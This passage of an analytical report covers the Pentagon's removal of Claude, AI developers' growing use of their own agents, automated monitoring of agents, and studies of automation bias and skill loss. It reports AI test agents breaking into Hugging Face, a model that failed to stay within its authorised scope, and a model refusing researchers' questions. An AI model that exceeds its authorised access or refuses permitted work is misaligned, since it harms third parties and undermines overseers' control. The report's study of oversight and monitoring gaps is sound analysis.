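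In mid-February 2026, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was escalating, Claude was still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

### Two claims about control

Anthropic says in a court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that in September it insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop those as well, and it refused.

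Each side said it was defending proper control. The Pentagon said it wouldn't let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". Pentagon officials also told Axios that the limits had too many grey areas to work in practice. The opposing concern was that surveillance law doesn't anticipate what AI could do with the personal information the Pentagon can already collect.

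The Pentagon wanted officials to control the tools they had bought. Anthropic wanted people to keep control of lethal force, and wanted limits on the government's surveillance of its citizens. These aims are compatible, but the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse a use that the law allows.

They have also described the restrictions differently. In a television interview in November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition.

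### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of the model in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". These details come from a summary of the later appeals court ruling, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

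The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington still upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that are never updated. The majority also found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations. Part of the evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved such refusals.

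The point about new versions applies to any organisation that buys AI. A hospital could keep its own copy of a model so that the supplier couldn't change it remotely. But the copy would fall behind newer models, and the hospital would have to go back to the supplier for a better one.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

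A court in California had reached the opposite result on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin set aside a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a narrower law, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Both rulings can stand because the narrower law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person".

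On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon could keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

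### From the order to the end of use

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Hegseth order an end to the use of Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal "as soon as practical", within 180 days at most |
| 8 June | Tech Times reports that the Pentagon is still testing replacements for classified systems |
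| 27 August | The six months run out |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent of the work has moved and the rest will follow by the end of the month |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |

The Pentagon finished removing Claude 39 days after the original deadline and 33 days after the 180-day limit of 2 September. Some parts of the military moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines wouldn't use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

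Other staff used Claude throughout the war. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that, in the week before the October statement, the Pentagon was still using it for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran.

That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement to reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Both accounts could be true if the last uses of Claude were outside Maven. But the BBC's sources described Maven as one of the main places where staff used Claude, and didn't say when that use had stopped.

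In November Michael said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work. This claim is narrower than the one in October, and it doesn't rule out that an office was still using Claude for something else.

### What it cost to remove Claude

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. Most of the difficulty in removing Claude came from the work that people had built around it.

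Maven relied on prompts and automated sequences of tasks that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reuters reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data. The Pentagon also had to order its contractors to find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it didn't know everywhere Claude was in use.

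Any replacement then needed security approval. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months, which shows why a six-month deadline looked ambitious in March. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. But the whole removal took just over seven months, perhaps because the Pentagon sped up its approvals or because putting another model into an approved platform needed less checking than a new system would have.

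Staff also had to learn the new models' weaknesses. Someone who has used Claude for a year knows which kinds of answer to double-check, but another model makes different mistakes. Kahn worried that people would keep looking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. She expected the change to be hardest for the most experienced users, who had built the most work around Claude.

Staff went back to doing some work by hand. One official told Reuters that they were using tools such as Excel for searches that Claude had handled. Nobody has published how much slower this was, so it is unknown how much of this searching staff can do without Claude.

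There is no public figure for the total cost of switching either. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but those are the prices of the services themselves.

Pentagon officials gave very different impressions of the disruption. In February one told Axios that separating from Anthropic would be "an enormous pain in the ass". In September Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

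Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to describe the result favourably, and he gave no figures. The complaints have weaknesses too, because they came mostly from anonymous staff and contractors who liked Claude, and many date from March, before the replacements were ready. Staff might well have lost several months of productivity and then ended up with models they liked just as much, in which case each account would be fair for a different period.

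Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, expected "minimal impacts" on its work because none of that work depended on a single supplier's model. If that was accurate, the company could remove Claude with little disruption because it had already paid for alternatives.

### Why it took 220 days

The BBC said it wasn't clear why the Pentagon missed its August deadline. Four explanations are plausible, and they imply different degrees of practical control that the Pentagon had.

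Kahn favours technical dependence as the explanation for the delay. She told the BBC that the time the removal took showed such systems "are not just plug and play". The rebuilding of Maven and the testing of replacements in June both support her view. But if Michael is right that Maven moved off Claude months before September, the most deeply integrated system did not cause the delay in the last few weeks. The Pentagon also sets its own rules for security approval, so it could have waived some checks, at the risk of putting an unsafe model on a secret network.

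Wartime need could have caused the same delay. The fighting began the day after the order, and the BBC's sources said the military viewed Claude as a critical tool for sorting information. Amodei said he didn't want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Like the warehouse manager, a commander in that position could order the software off but might decide that doing so would cause too much harm. Wartime need explains the Pentagon's continued use of Claude in March better than some staff's continued use of it in late September, when other models had been available for months.

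Some people preferred Claude. One contractor told Reuters that it was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building things with Claude. Others complied because they didn't want to end their careers over it. Preference probably slowed individual teams, but it is unlikely to hold up a direct order from the defence secretary for long on its own.

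Others expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting on an agreement before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They had some reason to wait, since Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August. The Pentagon announced the end of use ten days after it won in the appeals court, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people had been waiting for the ruling. Michael had already promised to finish by the end of September, and the pace of the work fits that promise. If 90 per cent of it took 195 days, the rest would have taken another 22 at the same rate, ending on 2 October.

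The evidence is incomplete, but technical dependence and the approval process probably account for most of the first six months, and some mixture of the other three causes for the overrun. The dates on which each system moved off Claude would help to settle this. Technical dependence would be the likelier cause if the most heavily adapted systems moved last, and wartime need if the systems supporting the war did.

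Only some of these explanations involve a loss of practical control. An organisation whose staff are waiting for a court case could stop using Claude but is unwilling to, whereas one that has to rebuild its software first can't stop quickly.

### One AI model replaced by others

The Pentagon sought other AI suppliers rather than trying to work without AI. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. So the 220 days measure how hard it was to leave one supplier, not how well the military could analyse intelligence without any language model. The only hint about that is that some staff went back to Excel.

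The Pentagon may even have become more dependent on AI while it was removing Claude. One official told DefenseScoop in September that he didn't let staff bring him work unless they had run it through AI at least once. He wanted to force them to learn a new skill, but a team that always uses AI gets little practice working without it.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, and the Pentagon now uses several. This should make the next removal much easier, as long as the suppliers don't share a cloud service or another weakness. But the backup for one AI system is now another, as at Yokkaichi, so using several doesn't help if every model is unavailable or untrustworthy at once.

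Having more suppliers also doesn't rule out another dispute over limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about what these limits mean, the Pentagon will at least have other models already in use.

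### Gradual loss of control in military AI

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory apply the gradual disempowerment argument to armed forces. Militaries face the same pressure as in the adoption game, but with more at stake than profit, so a military leader may conclude that it is irresponsible to keep human operators when AI systems are faster.

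Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might use arms control to insist that their adversaries keep humans in command. A country could want this even if it distrusted its enemy's officers, as long as it considered them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system pursuing military goals. Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but Fujimoto and Benz say there is no comparable way to verify how an AI model will behave.

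Their example of why human control matters is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify his leaders, who might have launched a nuclear attack. He correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov was able to doubt the warning and act on his doubt, but an officer who receives only an AI system's conclusion and has seconds to respond may be unable to do either. Still, one incident can't establish that people generally make better decisions than machines, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

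Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody can yet measure gradual disempowerment, even within armed forces alone. Researchers have no formal definition of it and don't know at what point human influence becomes too weak to recover, or which remedies work. They also struggle to tell when AI is helping people decide and when it is deciding for them. Fujimoto and Benz hope long-term studies might eventually detect the change before it does serious harm.

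The Pentagon could start collecting some of the data now. It could regularly have some analysts work without any language model, as California's grid operator could do to test its reviewers. It could also record how often analysts reject a target that a model suggests. If that rate fell, the model might have improved or the analysts might have stopped checking. To tell which, the Pentagon would have to test analysts with some suggestions that the organisers knew to be wrong.

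## Research: AI developers whose own work is increasingly done by AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other developers, so it still relies on a handful of companies to build AI and understand what they have built. At Anthropic and OpenAI, much of the work of making the next model is now done by AI agents, which are learned systems rather than rule-based automation.

Banks, power companies and ministries install models from these developers rather than training their own. A flaw introduced in training can reach all of a model's users at once, which makes the developer a possible source of common-mode failure across sectors. Customers also need the developer's staff when something goes wrong, as NATS needed its manufacturer's engineers. If those staff have to ask an AI how their own product works, there may be no one at either organization who understands the problem.

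### What the developers measure

The developers themselves published most of the figures, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), another Anthropic post (September 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Software that traces each line to its author |
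| Anthropic: output with AI, compared with none | About 4 times, March 2026 | 130 research staff, estimating their own output |
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models, from internal records |
| OpenAI: agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays, August 2026 | Usage records |
| OpenAI: successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half, in six months | An AI classifier |

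Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's main codebase. Company leaders have also put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. People have disputed such claims before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later questioned whether this had come true even at his own company.

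The share of lines written by AI doesn't measure who made the decisions. An engineer who asks for a feature, rejects two versions and accepts the third has decided a great deal without writing any code. Another engineer might accept a thousand lines without reading them. In both cases, the code would count as written by AI.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also considers its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain somewhat high. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. METR's previous research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

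The 26 per cent comes from a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent in March. Either way, most of the rise took about half a year. But the index is too high if Claude overrates its own part in the work, and a new version of the model doing the rating could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

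OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its figure, agents run for 3.1 hours for every hour a person works, equivalent to about three agents running throughout an eight-hour workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not the number of researchers that agents could replace. An agent that spends four hours on a dead end adds half a workday to the total. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

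Neither developer tries to measure its fallback capacity in these posts, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. If its engineers went back to their 2024 pace, they would merge 12.5 per cent (1 ÷ 8) as many lines of code as they do now. By the staff's own estimate, research teams would get 25 per cent (1 ÷ 4) as much done. Both results are probably too low, because the gains they are based on are probably overstated. Both also assume that people can still work as they did in 2024. One Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

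### Review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.75, which is less than three times faster. If the writing took no time at all, the job would still be only four times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that hasn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Once writing takes little time, a manager who wants more speed has to look for it in the review.

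Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful safety net. But engineers had written that code, and a Claude reviewer may do worse on code written by Claude, because the writer and the reviewer could share a blind spot, which would mean a high β in the beta-factor model.

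#### Doubling output at a software company

The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from outside the AI developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes into the codebase.

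The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is (30 ÷ 20) ÷ (24 ÷ 20) = 1.25 times as many pull requests.

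The main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The gain started at about 12 per cent and grew as people used the tools more. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so most other firms would probably gain less.

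Pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before. People were also working harder, since the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, but they couldn't keep up with the growth in pull requests.

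Something similar seems to happen in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to merge after a person first looked at them. Careful review of AI code may therefore take more effort per change, and reviewers also have more changes to review. Amazon's rule that a second person must approve changes to live systems works only if that person has time to read them.

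### What flat revert rates can hide

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share of proposals that merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts should have become more common if AI had filled the codebase with obviously broken code. He and colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The figures also suggest that staff could still undo single changes when they wanted to.

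But staff revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty and staff notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent and staff, who now read less of the code, notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 per cent. The faulty changes left in place have tripled, from 1 to 3 per cent of all changes. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain, and they say they can't rule out that either got worse.

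Revert rates are an even weaker measure of whether anyone understands the code. Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg function stayed on its servers for nine years without giving anyone a reason to remove it. Working code that no employee understands can stay just as long, until somebody has to change it quickly. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

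A company could test its engineers' understanding directly by picking 50 merged changes at random and asking the engineers responsible to explain each change, predict what it would do with an unusual input, and repair a planted fault, all without AI. If most engineers passed, the fall in human review would be much less worrying. If they could pass only with an AI's help, the company would depend on AI to fix the code as well as to write it.

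### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Better AI helps researchers find better methods, and better methods produce better AI. If this loop became strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computers, and everyone who has to check the results would have less and less time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it would have to be. In their basic model, the condition for "self-sustaining acceleration" is

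a + b × c > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent:

- a is the direct effect of past improvements on the rate of new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find.
- b is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of new improvements.
- c is the effect of better methods on how capable AI is.

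With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.7 for c, the total is 0.82. A 10 per cent improvement in methods then speeds up discovery by only about 8 per cent. Because discovery doesn't keep pace with what researchers already know, the growth rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and b rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.03 and growth would speed up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability by combining results from many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although it has been getting stronger.

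This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the true figure is lower than 9 per cent if those reports are inflated. Cunningham and colleagues also found almost no data on how much developers spend running AI for research, and they ask the companies to publish it. The model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to wait for visible acceleration. It uses a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. At 1.05, an effect would be only 16 per cent larger after three generations, which would be easy to miss. Conversely, a company that buys far more computers may progress quickly even with a number below 1.

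Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of human labour among the things that could weaken the loop, and that labour includes the people who must read code before it is merged. A developer that automates review therefore removes both a check on its AI and a constraint on the loop, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

### A week to recognise its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had probably attacked another company until a week after the attack ended, which is one measure of how well a developer could see what its agents were doing. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. METR's investigation, published in August, estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According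 to OpenAI's own report, the company discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July.

Seeing, the first of the five conditions for practical governability, was not met here. The agents were taking a test, not doing OpenAI's research, so we can't infer from the delay how quickly the company would have noticed trouble in its ordinary work. But one would expect a developer to watch most closely during a hacking test.

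Developers run so many agents that they have to use machines to watch them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system looked for problems afterwards and sent about 100,000 records a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reached a person.

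This is a reasonable way to use scarce human attention, as long as the filter picks the right 50. If it overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, the people reading those cases will never find out. They could check the filter by reading records at random, but finding rare problems requires large samples. If one record in 1,000 contained a problem, 50 random records would have only a 5 per cent chance of including one. For a 95 per cent chance, staff would need to read about 3,000 records, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

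Outsiders could do some of this reading. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators would be more useful if they could choose which records to read.

### Developers that stopped

OpenAI shut down a computing service that its training relied on on 20 July, the day it found out, and later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

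OpenAI went further in September, pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

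These decisions are good evidence that developers can still stop and sometimes choose to, even when stopping delays a product. In July, though, OpenAI didn't know there was anything to stop.

The pauses disrupted research less than they might appear to have done. On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, according to OpenAI, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount they used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total dropped by only about 2 per cent. The figures don't show how far the pauses set the work back, but they suggest that a rule to slow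 AI research would achieve little if it covered only one model, because researchers would move to another.

Stopping research is also easier for society than stopping an AI service. When OpenAI paused its training, people could keep using the models it had already released. The supermarket chain would have no such fallback if it switched off its warehouse software. The developer and its investors bear most of the immediate loss from a pause in research, although patients and others may wait longer for its results.

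As in the adoption game, a developer's main worry is its competitors. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single developer would mostly change who is in front, and says it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, provided inspectors could detect hidden training runs.

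A flaw discovered after release is much harder to deal with. The developer can stop training the next model within a day, but removing the current one from customers' systems could take months, as it did at the Pentagon.

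## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Many of the fallbacks in these cases need a person who can take over from a machine or notice when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes both jobs harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator. Those remaining tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

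Bainbridge wrote mainly about factories. A practised operator changing the temperature of a process makes a few small adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to its target. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy handling. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

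Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if an alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check those decisions.

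"Ironies of Automation" makes a prediction that researchers can now test, though it reports no new experiment. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

### Automation bias and skill loss

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is easy to confuse with skill loss, a decline in what people can do without the machine. Suppose warehouse software orders 2,000 sacks of flour for a group of shops that need 200. A clerk who knows the business well but approves the order without reading it shows automation bias, while one who reads it carefully but no longer knows how much flour the shops need has lost a skill.

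A researcher has to make the automated system give wrong answers to measure automation bias, and switch it off to measure skill loss. The two problems also need different remedies, because more training won't help a skilled clerk who has three seconds to check each order. But each problem can make the other worse. For example, a clerk who never checks orders gets no practice at judging them.

### The Polish endoscopists

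The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and switched it off on others.

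The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system in place, so that doctors could get used to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it. The rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

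The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with the AI on and 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, but the higher rate was no better than their rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou's (2025) review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites 44 trials in which detection averaged 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Zhou found the suggestion hard to support without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using AI.

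AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of their searching, and Zhou considers this an important gap. The patients also differed, and although adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, the researchers couldn't adjust for differences that the centres hadn't recorded. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

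Other research suggests otherwise. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a lapse of attention might disappear within weeks if a centre gave up AI, whereas doctors who had lost a skill would have to relearn it. Researchers could find out which it is by leaving the AI off for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

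### Developers who learn with AI

The later generations of operators that Bainbridge described never had the skill, so the relevant evidence is how AI affects people who are still learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write both programs for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

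The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group about 65 per cent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second program. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them.

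Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
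| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored as well as those who had no AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. So it seems possible to use AI and still learn. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have scored well anyway. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also cautions that the quiz came straight after the task and may not predict what people know months later.

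The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, because a developer using an agent doesn't have to think of questions to ask. Companies could test this by giving new staff the same kind of quiz after their first month with an agent.

### Do people correct biased advice?

A supervisor with all the necessary skills may still let mistakes through. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment on this for the European Commission's research centre and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to decide whom to hire or lend to. Some got recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair.

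In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed an AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Advice from the fair AI made their choices less biased by gender but not by nationality. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

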